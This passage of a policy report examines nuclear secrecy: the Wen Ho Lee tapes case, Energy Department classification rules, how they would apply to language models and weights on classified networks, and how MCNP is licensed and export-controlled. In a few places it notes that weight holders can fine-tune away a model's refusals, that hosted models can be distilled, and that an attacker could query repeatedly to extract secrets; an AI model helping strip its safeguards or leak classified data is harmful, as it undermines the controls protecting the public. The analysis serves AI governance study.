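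An appeals court blocked the release, but on September 13 Lee pleaded guilty to one count. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), he admits willfully keeping a tape he knew he was not permitted to have outside X Division. The tape held the source code of a classified program for radiation transport, the same general subject as MCNP. Judge Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, and the government dropped the other 58 counts. In return, Lee had to state under oath what he had done with the tapes and answer questions for up to ten days. Parker apologized to him for the way the government had held him.

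Reno and Freeh said they accepted the plea mainly to find out what had happened to the tapes. They also feared a trial. Parker had ruled in Lee's favor on the use of classified evidence, and the government expected to have to reveal weapons information in open court to prove the files were sensitive.

Nobody is sure how many tapes there were. The indictment listed ten, seven of them missing, while Orr reported 15, nine of them missing. Two days before the plea, Lee disclosed that he had copied some or all of the tapes, which raised the government's count of missing tapes to 14 or more. He said he had thrown them away in January 1999. FBI agents searched a New Mexico landfill in late 2000 and reportedly did not find them.

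### How secret was the material?

Prosecution witnesses said the files would be disastrous in the wrong hands. Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos, testified that they could "change the global strategic balance". According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, said they would help someone develop anything from a simple terrorist weapon to the best US design.

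The defense had experts of similar standing. John Richter, a weapons designer at Los Alamos for 40 years, testified that 99 percent of the information was publicly available. Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, argued that countries with nuclear weapons had their own codes and would prefer them. Walter Goad, a retired Los Alamos scientist, thought that only a group already heavily involved in weapon design could benefit from the tapes, and only slightly.

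In *Written Statement of Stephen M. Younger* (2000), Younger conceded that much of the physics in a design code is unclassified, but wrote that the combination of approximations that predicts a weapon's performance well enough is secret. Because no computer can handle every detail, designers must know what they can leave out. Experienced physicists could waste a lot of time finding approximations that were accurate and fast enough. Los Alamos had learned which ones worked through decades of effort by hundreds of people and more than a thousand nuclear tests.

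This argument can be right even if nearly every ingredient is public. Suppose a code must represent ten physical processes, and the open literature offers three ways to approximate each. That gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible combinations. A designer could record the best one in two bytes, a negligible part of 806 megabytes, and every method in it would be public. A newcomer would not have to try every combination, because some processes can be checked separately in the laboratory. But some errors appear only when the processes interact, and without test results the newcomer could not easily tell which combination was right.

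The percentage of the tapes' contents that was public is a poor measure of their value. Even if 99 percent was public, the other 1 percent of 400,000 pages is 4,000 pages, and the input decks for actual weapons were certainly not public. Younger added that only nuclear testing could provide some of the material data.

Richter's better argument was that the real "crown jewels" were the results of the nuclear tests, not the codes. This weakens the case for treating a solver as the main secret, but it does not make these tapes harmless. The government's summary, *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), lists libraries reflecting data from actual weapons tests among the copied files. If that description is accurate, Lee had taken some of what Richter considered most valuable. Reno and Freeh also said that the defense experts admitted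 they had not examined the tapes.

The prosecution's larger claims are harder to accept. Younger himself acknowledged that a threatening weapon still requires nuclear material, special engineering skills and a capable scientific staff. Robinson agreed that building a bomb is not easy even with a blueprint. Richter accepted that the tapes could shift a regional balance of power in the wrong hands, but he doubted that any nation would build a bomb from them.

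Much of the disagreement was therefore about who might get the tapes. Agnew was thinking of countries such as China that already had an arsenal. Younger worried about those countries too, but also about countries without nuclear weapons, which might use the codes to design crude ones without testing them. His argument about approximations is persuasive for these countries, because they have no tests of their own to learn from. Judge Parker found all the scientists credible and said they had left him with a confused picture. Hoffman (2000) reported in *Lee Ruling Challenges Prosecutors* that Parker saw a genuine "philosophical" debate.

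### Need to know and insider copying for weights

Need to know would be difficult to enforce inside a trained model. A classified network can show a user one document and hide another, but a model trained on both may draw on either in any answer. If a laboratory trained one model on data from all three active Sigma categories, every user would need all three authorizations. Separate models would solve this, but three categories allow eight possible sets of authorizations, so the laboratory might have to train and maintain up to eight models. It may be better to train the model on less sensitive material and keep the classified documents in a searchable store, where the network can check each request.

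Copying is easier to restrict, because people can use a model by sending prompts to a server, without having its weights. A laboratory could decide separately who needs to use a model and who needs to hold its weights. It could let hundreds of cleared scientists query the model while allowing only a few administrators to handle the file.

The few who remain would be in Lee's position, and his case is discouraging. Los Alamos had an automated system for detecting unusual computer activity, yet classified files stayed on the open network until 1999. In 1995 Lee signed a waiver that allowed the laboratory to audit his computer use, but investigators overlooked it and did not examine his office computers until March 1999. In August 1997 the FBI director told Energy Department officials that the stalled investigation was no reason to leave Lee's access in place. The Congressional Research Service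 reports that the department removed it 16 months later. More monitoring of the people who hold weights would help only if someone looked at the results and had the authority to act on them.

Robinson saw evidence of planning in how carefully Lee had assembled a complete set of codes, data and decks. Weights need no such assembly after training, and one copy may contain everything the model learned. But the file would be much larger. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, about 250 times the quantity Orr reported, so an unauthorized transfer should at least be easier to notice.

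A developer should also settle the status of its weights before anyone copies them. The government changed the classification of Lee's files after he had copied them, which gave his lawyers one of their best arguments. Its fear of revealing secrets at trial also helped push it toward a plea. If weights are protected because of the weapons information the model can produce, a prosecutor in a theft case might have to show a jury that same information.

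Restrictions on files would still not cover the kind of knowledge that Younger described. The engineers who train a model learn which data, settings and shortcuts are good enough, often after many failed runs, and they can take much of that knowledge to another employer without copying a file.

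## Classifying what codes and models produce

Access rules work only if someone has decided which files are secret. A weapons code can produce gigabytes of numbers overnight, and a language model on the same network would add thousands of pages of prose. Staff must protect all of this output before they know what it contains.

### Who decides, and from what

A derivative classifier compares a document with existing guidance rather than judging from scratch whether disclosure would do harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* allows only specially trained people, working in their own fields, to make these decisions about Restricted Data. (FRD and TFNI are two related categories of nuclear secrets.) These classifiers may rely on a classification guide, which lists the level and category of each topic; a bulletin that supplements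 the guides; or an earlier document whose classified passages are individually marked.

According to Sinkula, classifiers at Los Alamos hold a Q clearance, retake a test every two years, and are almost always senior scientists or engineers. They may raise a document's classification but not lower it.

The Department of Energy's order *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) applies the classification system to contractors whose work may generate classified information. UCOR, one such contractor, states in its notice *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed* that if guidance exists for a subject, every new document in that subject needs a review, even if its contents turn out to be unclassified.

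Classifiers may not release information just because a classification guide doesn't mention it. If two topics in the guide fit equally well but have different levels, classifiers use the stricter one until someone clarifies the matter. If no topic fits, the question goes to the Director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers the information and 90 days to make an initial determination if it does not. Until then, the document must be protected as at least Secret Restricted Data, even though the Director must ultimately decide against classification if significant doubt remains.

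### From run to marked document

In the invented shielding calculation, a scientist runs a code on the classified network for a 10 cm wall, using the adjusted μ of 0.52 per cm. The code returns a transmitted share of 0.55%, and she pastes the figure into a draft report.

The draft is now a working paper. She dates it, marks every page with the highest level and category it might contain, and protects it accordingly. No classifier has to review it yet. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a classifier must review it once she sends it outside the group producing it, files it permanently, or keeps it for more than 180 days after the last change.

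The classifier considers how people use the information, what a reader could infer from it, and which other facts it could be combined with. The figure of 0.55% means little alone, but the report also gives the wall's thickness, so a reader could work out the classified value, 0.52. The classifier finds the topic in the classification guide that covers such values, marks the report at the level listed there, and puts his own name and the guide's title and date on the front page.

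If the scientist wants most of the report to circulate freely, she can move the classified figures to a separate addendum. The main text might say only that less than 1% of the radiation gets through. A reader could work out from this that μ is above 0.46, but would already expect that from the published table, which gives 0.50. The classifier would still have to check the sentence against the guide, and the laboratory's Classification Office would also have to review any version for the public.

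Under the regulation, output from a classified computer system needs no further review if it is a properly marked working paper or a final product that an authorized person has reviewed and marked. Staff must review any other output "in accordance with § 1045.30", but that section contains only definitions. This is presumably a mistake for § 1045.125, which describes a review.

### Protect as Restricted Data

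For decades the laboratories produced too much output to review it this way. Hoffman (2000), in *Lee Data Constraints Unclear*, describes how weapons scientists in the late 1950s checked their calculations on stacks of computer printouts. Any page might contain a secret, but there were not enough safes to hold them all. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore created "Protect as Restricted Data", or PARD, a set of handling rules for output that nobody had classified. Bob Clark, a former Los Alamos physicist, recalled that code scientists could fill several boxes a week in the 1960s and 1970s. When the boxes in the hall became a fire hazard, guards began collecting them weekly for the incinerator.

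A 1995 Los Alamos manual, quoted in Broad (2000), *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified*, justified the PARD label by citing the "high volume of output and the low density of potentially classified data". Inside a secure area, scientists could leave PARD printouts on their desks overnight, but not Secret documents.

The Department of Energy's *Classified Information Systems Security Manual* (1999) allowed trained users to apply the label themselves. Only people with a Q clearance and a need to know could see the output, and staff had to review it before sending it to another site. The label applied only to paper, so the same numbers inside the computer counted as Secret Restricted Data.

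Los Alamos had nevertheless extended PARD to electronic files. Its computer security scale ranked PARD files just above unclassified ones and below even Confidential Restricted Data. A table of numbers could therefore be less protected on a disk than the department intended, because it would have been PARD if printed. Ray Holmer, who directed operations in the department's cybersecurity office, told Hoffman that he had not known about the lower ranking.

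The extension to files also removed a practical safeguard, the bulk of paper. The 400,000 pages that officials attributed to Wen Ho Lee would have filled 80 boxes of 5,000 sheets each, and someone would probably have noticed him carrying them out. Prosecution exhibits suggested that Lee relabeled PARD files as unclassified so that the network would let him transfer them.

Holmer's explanation of the label shows how awkward it had become. "We know it's classified because it came out of a classified computer," he said, but also, "Legally, we can't call it classified until it's undergone a classification review." The department ordered an end to PARD by June 30, 2002. Los Alamos and Livermore had asked for that much time to classify the old data and copy it to other media.

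### Four answers from a model

A language model on a classified network would raise the same problem with text. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction* defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge, as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". That definition does not require a human author. If a user saves an answer that might contain Restricted Data, the saved answer is a working paper until someone reviews it.

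A model's answer is easiest to classify when it repeats a secret word for word. If a classification guide covers the fact, the classifier marks the answer to match. Paraphrasing makes no difference, because the regulation defines a source document to include one whose information is restated in a new form. Tracing the source may be harder. A classifier can rely on an earlier document only if its passages are individually marked, which is optional for Restricted Data. If the model does not identify its source, the classifier has to work from the guides.

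A model given only open papers might also correctly infer a value that a guide lists as classified. The classifier must still mark the answer as classified, because the test is whether its substance matches the guide, not how the model arrived at it. The regulation requires a review even of text taken directly from the open literature, since published material can still be classified.

If no guide covers the inferred value, the Director decides. One criterion in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* is whether the information is "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers". The regulation does not specify whether this covers information an engineer could get from a commercial model in a minute. Lee's lawyers also appealed to what readers could derive from open sources, the Los Angeles Times reported, but his plea ended the case before trial.

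The rules are least clear about false but plausible design claims, such as a wrong dimension for a weapon part. The Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" on weapon design and does not require the data to be true. But a wrong dimension is not a fact or knowledge, and a topic in a classification guide that classifies the real dimension does not obviously cover the wrong one.

There are good reasons to protect such a claim even if it is false. The reviewer may not know that it is false. If reviewers released the false claims and withheld the true ones, their decisions would reveal which claims were true. A reader who saw nine of ten candidate values for a quantity released would know that the tenth was correct. Sinkula describes a related rule, under which a US technical evaluation that confirms or casts doubt on foreign nuclear information is itself Restricted Data. A reviewer's note that a model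 has a US design wrong should presumably be treated the same way. A claim that is false about US weapons can also still describe a crude device that would work.

A summary can reveal a secret by joining facts that are each unclassified. For example, officials presume that the mere presence of a material at a named Energy Department site is unclassified, and the fact that the site makes a certain component may be public. A sentence joining the two suggests that the component contains the material, which could be secret. The rule on association lets a classifier mark the sentence as classified if a guide supports it. A summary of many items may instead fall under the rule on compilation.

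Both rules depend on having a definite document to examine. They do not specify whether a classifier should judge one answer, a whole conversation, or everything a user has asked that month. Two users might each receive half of a classified association and then put the halves together. Someone who asks a model for a summary may also not realize that it has combined any facts, whereas a human author chooses which ones to combine.

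### How much review would be needed

If 1,000 users each received 50 answers a day, and each answer took two minutes to review, the reviews would take 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours, a day. The laboratory would need 209 reviewers working eight-hour days without breaks, or about one for every five users. Many of them would be senior scientists whose time the model was supposed to save.

The laboratory could postpone most of this work for 180 days under the rule on working papers. If people used the model every day, the laboratory would have stored nine million answers by then. Deleting them on day 179 would avoid the review but also destroy the record investigators would need if someone had misused the model.

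Reviewing only the answers that people want to file or send elsewhere would take much less time. If those were one answer in 50, the load would fall to 33 hours a day, or enough work for about four reviewers.

PARD would have been a poor fit for these answers. The 1999 manual limited it to output in which a few secrets were hard to spot among a mass of unclassified data. A model answering questions from weapons reports could produce many secrets in plain English.

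### System-high marking and over-classification

The simplest policy is system-high marking, which treats everything on a network as having the highest classification the network handles until someone shows otherwise. Holmer said this had always been the Energy Department's policy. It requires almost no labor as long as the material stays on the network.

Moving a file to a less protected system takes more work. A security procedure called *Trusted Download* assigns the review to a "knowledgeable user" who is an expert on the data and knows the relevant classification guides well. Reading the text is not enough, because the unused space at the end of a stored file can contain stray bytes of classified data from the computer's memory.

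The main drawback of system-high marking is over-classification. A temporary marking is not formally a classification decision, but it becomes permanent if nobody reviews the document. Scientists who see the same Secret label on a weapon dimension and a lunch schedule will probably take the label less seriously. Sinkula also warns that over-classification can stop agencies from sharing information, because their clearance requirements differ.

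Disagreement over what to classify predates language models. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), which a contractor completed in 1992 after more than 200 interviews, found that many interviewees believed the department classified considerably too much but disagreed on what it should release.

The rules count over-classifying as misclassification, and anyone with access to a document may challenge its status and should get a first response within 60 days. Such challenges may work for a disputed report, but they would hardly work for 50,000 new answers a day.

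### Automated review

A laboratory could use software to screen the answers first. Keyword searches are the crudest method, and the Department of Energy says that its list of warning terms for nuclear secrets cannot determine what is classified. An answer can reveal a design without using any of the terms, and an unclassified article on astrophysics may use several of them.

Even a better filter would make many errors at this volume. In another example with invented figures, 10% of the 50,000 daily answers contain classified information, and the filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

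| | Classified answers | Unclassified answers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged for human review | 4,950 | 2,250 | 7,200 |
| Passed | 50 | 42,750 | 42,800 |

Reviewing only the flagged answers would take people 240 hours a day instead of 1,670. But if the laboratory released everything the filter passed, 50 classified answers would get out every day, or 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. On the classified network, the same errors would be mostly harmless. Such a filter is therefore more useful for deciding which documents a person should review first than for deciding which can leave the network.

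The regulation would probably prevent software from making the final decision, because a derivative classifier is a trained person with expertise in the subject, and the marked document must identify that person. The filter would also be sensitive. At Los Alamos, only derivative classifiers may possess the classification guides, so a program trained on the guides could not be given to every user.

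### Terrier and the user's permissions

Los Alamos already runs a chatbot, Terrier, on its classified network. It lets researchers search more than two million documents by asking questions (Bartman 2026, *Fetching for knowledge*). The program's manager estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's eight decades of documents, so the team uses language models to summarize them and pick out keywords.

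Terrier uses retrieval, which means it finds documents relevant to a question and builds its answer from them instead of relying on what a model learned in training. *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI* (Ham, 2026) calls it "permission-aware". Terrier links each document it takes in to the groups of people who need to know its contents. Presumably the chatbot then searches only the documents open to the user's groups. Its answers include links to the documents used, so a classifier could trace a secret in an answer to its source.

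This design handles need to know well, but only if the laboratory groups documents correctly. If it assigned one document in 1,000 to the wrong group (an invented rate), the wrong people could open about 2,000 of the two million.

Permissions also don't determine how to classify a new answer, because a user may be allowed to read two documents whose combination is more sensitive than either. False design claims could appear in Terrier's answers too. Bartman stresses that Terrier responds with results from documents, but Ham lists preventing hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) among the project's challenges, so the language model evidently writes enough of the text to make errors.

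### What output review would mean for the weights

Reviewing a sample of a model's answers may not be enough to show that its weights are safe for a less protected network. If a laboratory's reviewers spent 100 hours reading 3,000 randomly chosen answers and found nothing classified, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of classified answers was below about 0.1%, because a rate that high would produce a clean sample only about one time in 20. But if the model gave 50,000 answers a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 50 classified answers daily.

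The sample would also consist of ordinary users' questions. Someone trying to extract a secret would ask different questions and could keep asking until one worked.

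## How MCNP is distributed

The US government controls who may have MCNP but mostly does not restrict the results people produce with it. Users apply to RSICC, the software center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which sends approved applicants a copy for their own computers. A smaller group of users may run the code only on RSICC's computer.

### What MCNP computes and who uses it

MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle) follows simulated particles one at a time through a model of an object and uses random numbers to determine what happens to each. In the shielding example, where μ is 0.5 per cm, such a code would draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and set the distance to a photon's first collision at −ln(r)/μ. If r is 0.5, the photon travels about 1.4 cm before colliding. A photon crosses the 10 cm slab without colliding only if r is below 0.0067, which matches the share from the formula. Out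 of a million photons, about 6,740 get through, with a standard error of about 80.

For a flat slab, the formula is much quicker, but it counts only the photons that never collide and is little help with complicated shapes. MCNP keeps following a particle after it scatters, and can also follow the new neutrons released when a neutron causes fission. According to the *MCNP® Code Version 6.3.1 Release Notes* from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), such calculations can replace expensive experiments. Engineers use the code to design reactors and shielding, to plan work in nuclear medicine, and to check that stored nuclear material cannot start a chain reaction.

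Los Alamos finished the first official version of MCNP in 1977, and the package now contains about 500,000 lines of source code and utilities (Rising, 2025, *MCNP6 Developments*). The first public release came in 1983 (Kulesza and Baird, 2025, *On the MCNP Forum and its Community*). The Oak Ridge center's newsletter urged people to get the code right away, while Los Alamos was still testing it in-house, so that they could send in corrections.

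MCNP almost reverses the pattern of a weapons code, whose secrets lie largely in its data and decks. Rising notes that Los Alamos offers the nuclear data libraries and the theory manual on its websites, and users write their own decks. The controlled item is the working program. (RSICC nevertheless tells its customers not to post software manuals on the internet.)

### A request to RSICC

An engineer at a US company who wants to use MCNP to check shipping casks for spent reactor fuel must first register with RSICC. She gives her full name, every citizenship she holds, her residency status, and her employer's name and address. She also needs a work e-mail address, since RSICC does not accept Gmail or Hotmail, according to *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, a presentation by the center's director (Valentine, 2023).

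She then logs in, accepts a license and an export control agreement, chooses a package, and describes how she will use it. In its April newsletter, RSICC (2026) asks for the type of calculation and the application, not just "research" or "training", and for reactor work it also asks for the type of reactor and its purpose. Valentine gives criticality safety calculations for transporting commercial reactor fuel as an example of an acceptable use, so her request should pass. She must also declare any possible work on the nuclear fuel cycle, because the export rules restrict help with activities such as enrichment and reprocessing.

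When someone requests MCNP, RSICC checks their employer against the government's lists of denied parties and their purpose against the export rules, even if they live and work in the United States. The Energy Department's nonproliferation office must also review the request if the person is a citizen of a country outside the department's list of generally approved destinations, even if they are also a citizen of an approved country.

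The code is free, but RSICC charges most customers a fee to cover its costs. From November 2025, the fee is $940 for an ordinary request and $1,182 for one that needs the longer review, so the extra review apparently costs about $242. Nuclear engineering students and staff at US universities pay nothing. Students usually wait about two weeks, according to LANL's *How To Get The MCNP Code*, and longer at the start of the academic year, when requests peak.

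RSICC delivers software by download or on disk. It sends disks to foreign customers by airmail, which can take six to eight weeks, and gives no tracking information, even when the government has spent weeks deciding whether to release the code.

### The license and the export agreement

A 2018 form of RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code* allows only the named person to use the code, only for the purpose stated in the request, and only while employed at the named organization. The licensee may copy the code only for backup or archiving. The licensee may also modify it, but only the copyright owner may make derivative works. The form does not explain how these two terms fit together. Presumably a user may adapt her own copy but may not turn it into a separate product.

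The other document is RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*, dated June 7, 2016. It prohibits distribution to any company or citizen of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. The licensee must also promise that she is not on any of several government blacklists, and that her use will have no direct or indirect connection with:

- military work, spacecraft, satellites or missiles, unless the US government authorizes and sponsors the work without foreign involvement
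- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or their precursors
- activities that the Commerce Department prohibits.

RSICC does not appear to have published a newer form, although the country list may be out of date. In 2023 Valentine named Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria as examples of sanctioned countries, but not Sudan. The main terms had not changed by December 2024, when Valentine's update, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, listed the same limits on re-export and military use.

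### Source code and executable

Programmers write and read source code, which a compiler translates into an executable that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. RSICC offers MCNP with or without the source code. LANL tells US citizens they may request either package and advises non-US citizens to request only the executable.

LANL's only stated reason is that this avoids possible delays in approval. Reviewers probably worry more about the source because a reader can learn much more from it. The reader could see how Los Alamos solved its numerical problems, change what the code does, reuse parts of it, or combine it with a program that simulates something else. A user with only the executable can solve any problem the program accepts but cannot easily do these things.

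Withholding the source code therefore protects knowledge of how the program is written better than it protects the ability to calculate with it, because the engineer with the casks would get the same answers from either package.

The distinction between access to the source code and access to the executable is harder to maintain on a shared computer. RSICC recommends that administrators delete the source code after installing MCNP, because some users may have a license only for the executable. Administrators also need a license because they can open the files, but that license does not entitle them to run calculations if administration is their only job.

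### How many copies

RSICC has distributed over 23,000 copies of MCNP since 2010, and over 1,000 a year in the past decade, according to *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), a paper from the center. About 50% went to US universities and to organizations that RSICC's government sponsors support. Over 27% went to foreign organizations, and over 22% to other domestic ones.

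The total has since grown quickly, to over 28,000 by December 2024 according to Valentine. Quarterly figures in his slides add up to 3,029 copies for fiscal 2024. His February 2024 presentation, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, gives figures totaling 1,682 for the year before. The increase is likely due to a new version, MCNP6.3, which RSICC began offering in late August 2023.

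The 28,000 copies distributed since 2010 went to a smaller number of people, because a user who wants a new version has to request another copy. That figure is hard to reconcile with Kulesza and Baird, who used details that Valentine supplied and show only 24,598 licenses since 1994. RSICC may count a bundle of several codes as several copies. A sample record from RSICC (2023) lists MCNP6.1, MCNP5 and a related code, MCNPX, as a single package.

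US citizens held 73% of the licenses in the lower count. France, Britain, Canada and South Korea had the largest shares of the rest. Whichever total is right, this is a wide distribution for a code the government regards as useful to proliferators.

### Running the code without holding it

In 2014 RSICC set up a secure server for people who could not otherwise use certain codes. Citizens of countries such as Russia, India and China normally could not get MCNP, as FedScoop's *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals* reported in 2015, but those working at US national laboratories, universities or companies could apply to use the server. About 80 people had access. Most were foreign nationals at US universities, according to Valentine's *Knowledge Management*.

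A user uploads an input deck, RSICC's server runs it, and the user gets the results. The server accepts only plain text files and has no connection to the laboratory's ordinary computers. It holds executables but no source code. Valentine told FedScoop that staff had taken steps to stop the executables from working on any other machine. According to ORNL's *Computing Resources*, users have access to neither the executables nor the source code. RSICC copies and keeps all of users' input and output files.

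The server also replaced a slower kind of hosted access. Contributors to ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, had been sending their decks to someone at Oak Ridge to run, so mistakes took much longer to find and fix. On the server, they could see the error message and try again at once.

The talk abstract *International Secure Platform for Export-Controlled Computing Tools* presents the server as an alternative to distributing codes that someone might divert to other purposes. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told FedScoop that MCNP was not a complete weapon design tool but could do calculations that would support weapon design, and that letting graduate students explore reactor designs was not a good enough reason to widen access.

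Sara Pozzi, a nuclear engineering professor at the University of Michigan, was not sure why people saw a risk. Some of her foreign students already used Geant4, an open-source toolkit that often gave similar results but took much longer. If so, withholding MCNP slows users down more than it denies them a capability. But Valentine, answering Lyman, argued that MCNP was better validated than many similar codes, which partly undercuts this point. That validation would be most valuable to users who have no experiments of their own to check against, including a weapons program in that position.

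Valentine also thought it unlikely that anyone would do illicit work on a system that keeps every file. This is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but it assumes that someone would check the files, and in Wen Ho Lee's case investigators failed to do so for years. An input deck can also be hard to judge, since it need not state what the object is for.

The server is still in use. RSICC charges $1,750 for access, nearly twice its ordinary fee. People RSICC has approved only for the server may not use its codes anywhere else. Licensees who have their own copy may run it on a commercial cloud service if the computers are in the United States and meet a Defense Department security standard.

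### Versions, old copies and derivatives

Later public releases included MCNP4B in 1997, MCNP4C in 2000 and MCNP5 in 2003. Los Alamos also had a separate code, MCNPX, which handled more kinds of particles and higher energies. Developers spent several years merging the two and released the result in 2013 as MCNP6.1, according to *The MCNP®6 code* (2025). MCNP6.2 followed in 2018 and MCNP6.3 in 2023. LANL announced on September 18, 2025, that MCNP6.3.1 was available from RSICC, about four months after the developers had sent it there.

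Each license covers one version, to help keep track of nuclear software. A person licensed only for MCNP5 may not use MCNP6.1, and the administrator of a shared computer is supposed to enforce this. Read literally, the rule requires an MCNP6.3 user to get a new license for MCNP6.3.1, even though that release consists largely of corrections. This can delay users from getting fixes for known errors, including one that could produce physically impossible negative absorption rates.

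An MCNP license does not expire when a new version appears, and RSICC will supply earlier versions from its archive on request for another fee. Under terms made explicit in February 2015, the license ends when the user changes employer or purpose, and a user who still needs the code must apply again. RSICC asks people who leave a job or retire to return their disks, or to break them and send photographs showing the package name.

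The export agreement applies the Energy Department's rules to MCNP and "MCNP derivative codes", and Valentine uses the phrase "any variant", but neither defines its term. A copy with a few hundred changed lines would surely count, but a program that someone writes from the public theory manual, without seeing the source, probably would not, even if it gave the same answers.

Access to MCNP is controlled, but Los Alamos has released one of its components, CGMF, as open-source software. CGMF simulates what comes out of a fission event. Rising expects the laboratory to release more such tools.

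### What a license cannot enforce

Once a copy is on the user's computer, RSICC depends mostly on what people tell it. Licensees report their own job changes, and the operator of a shared computer sends RSICC a list of users each year. Some universities also run their own checks. Purdue University's *RSICC License Request*, for example, requires a user to show the license, the export agreement and RSICC's approval e-mail before getting access to the university's server. A photograph of a broken disk doesn't prove that every copy is gone, because the license allows backups, and users who downloaded the code have no disk to break.

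RSICC also cannot confirm what recipients use the code for. The engineer who received MCNP for work on shipping casks could use it for something else, and nobody at Oak Ridge would see it. RSICC's published rules don't describe a technical lock on delivered copies like the one on the server's executables.

The government can also tighten the rules after most copies have been distributed. The Energy Department has asserted control over all versions of SCALE, an Oak Ridge code for similar problems. RSICC dates this to February 2023, but in slides from December 2024 Valentine still described the decision as pending and counted over 12,000 copies distributed since 2010. The department could restrict future requests, but it had no practical way to retrieve copies from people who would no longer qualify.

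In a 2023 presentation, Valentine wrote that RSICC had distributed over 150,000 software and data packages "without issue". He also mentioned that the FBI, the Energy Department's inspector general and the US Attorney General's Office had used RSICC's licensing records in several investigations of customers. He may have meant that RSICC had handled the packages properly, or the investigations may have found nothing wrong. Either way, RSICC sees so little of what its customers do that the absence of known problems is weak evidence that there were none.

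The records are more useful after someone has misused the code. An MCNP licensee has signed a statement naming the version, the employer and the permitted use, so claiming a misunderstanding would be much harder than it was for Lee, whose lawyers could argue about an ambiguous label on his files.

### The same procedure for model weights

A developer could license weights to named people much as RSICC licenses MCNP, asking for each person's citizenship, employer and purpose and rejecting vague answers. This would work for a few thousand specialists but not for a mass-market product, because screening a million users at RSICC's basic fee would cost $940 million.

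The three forms of access to MCNP do not all have a counterpart for weights.

| Access to MCNP | What the user can do | Counterpart for weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Run, read and modify the program | A delivered weights file, which the user can run and modify but not read |
| Executable only | Run the program | No close counterpart |
| Cloud server | Submit decks and receive results | A hosted model that answers prompts |

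Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune the model, including to remove its refusals, without understanding what the numbers mean. A developer who wants people to use a model but not change it therefore has to host it. Hosting would also let the developer keep the prompts and answers, as RSICC keeps input decks and results, and close an account when the user changes jobs.

Hosting is less secure for a language model than for MCNP in one respect. A user could collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The developer would have to watch for bulk collection as well as dangerous questions.

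Distillation also makes "derivative" harder to define. A fine-tuned model is clearly a derivative of the original. A distilled model contains none of the original weights, yet it may have learned the same weapons knowledge. A license covering only models made by altering the original file would exclude the distilled model but include a small fine-tuned one that only translates weather reports. Judging each model by what it can do would avoid both errors, but someone would have to test every new version.

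RSICC's practice of licensing each version separately makes more sense for model weights than for MCNP's bug fixes, because a new model may contain much more knowledge than the last one. A developer should still give existing licensees safety corrections without requiring a new application. Otherwise some would keep using the uncorrected version while they waited for approval.

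## Which export rules govern nuclear simulation software

RSICC requires its customers to sign a single export agreement, but several departments administer the rules behind it. Another program with much the same physics as MCNP may not need a license, depending on what triggers each set of rules. Part 810 applies to particular activities, such as helping a foreign company build a reactor, while the EAR and the ITAR mainly cover listed items.

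Few other countries divide the work this way. *Nuclear Export Controls* (Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus, 2012), a study for the US nuclear industry, counted four US agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which separately licenses exports of reactors, components and nuclear material. In Japan a single ministry handled all of these.

### What triggers each regime

Part 810 applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who directly or indirectly takes part in producing special nuclear material abroad. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, the covered activities include enriching uranium, making reactor fuel, developing or operating reactors, producing heavy water and reprocessing spent fuel. Commercial reactors are covered because they produce plutonium as a by-product. Part 810 does not cover fusion reactors as such, or weapon design, which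 the rules on Restricted Data already cover.

Because Part 810 covers assistance as well as technology, an engineer can violate it just by giving advice. The department has issued a general authorization for most covered activities in countries on an approved list, so the exporter does not have to apply but must report the activity within 30 days of starting it. Other activities need specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy, as does any help with enrichment or reprocessing, even for a close ally. In 2012 Glasgow and colleagues put the wait for a specific authorization at six months to well over a year.

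Entry 0D999 on the EAR's list covers simulation software. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, as it stood on August 12, 2026, the entry includes software for neutronic calculations (how neutrons multiply and spread), radiation transport and hydrodynamics. A weapons physics code has to do all three. The entry itself requires a license only for North Korea and Iraq, but other parts of the EAR add embargoes on particular countries and can require a license when the exporter knows that a buyer will use an item for nuclear explosives. Items that Commerce regulates but does not list, called EAR99, usually need a license only under these additional rules.

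The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply to articles on the US Munitions List and to technical data directly related to them. Category XVI is titled "Nuclear Weapons Related Articles", but most such articles are no longer in it. In 2013 the State Department proposed removing them because the Energy Department already controlled most of their exports under the Atomic Energy Act. The proposal, *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, would have left only tools that model or simulate the environments that nuclear detonations create, or the effects of those environments. The State Department revised the category in a final rule in January 2014.

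### When two regimes seem to apply

Each set of rules contains an exception for the others. The ITAR do not apply to nuclear weapons articles to the extent that the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls their export under the Atomic Energy Act, according to the text on FindLaw. The Commerce list leaves out items that another agency exclusively controls. Part 810 does not apply to exports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the State Department or the Commerce Department has authorized.

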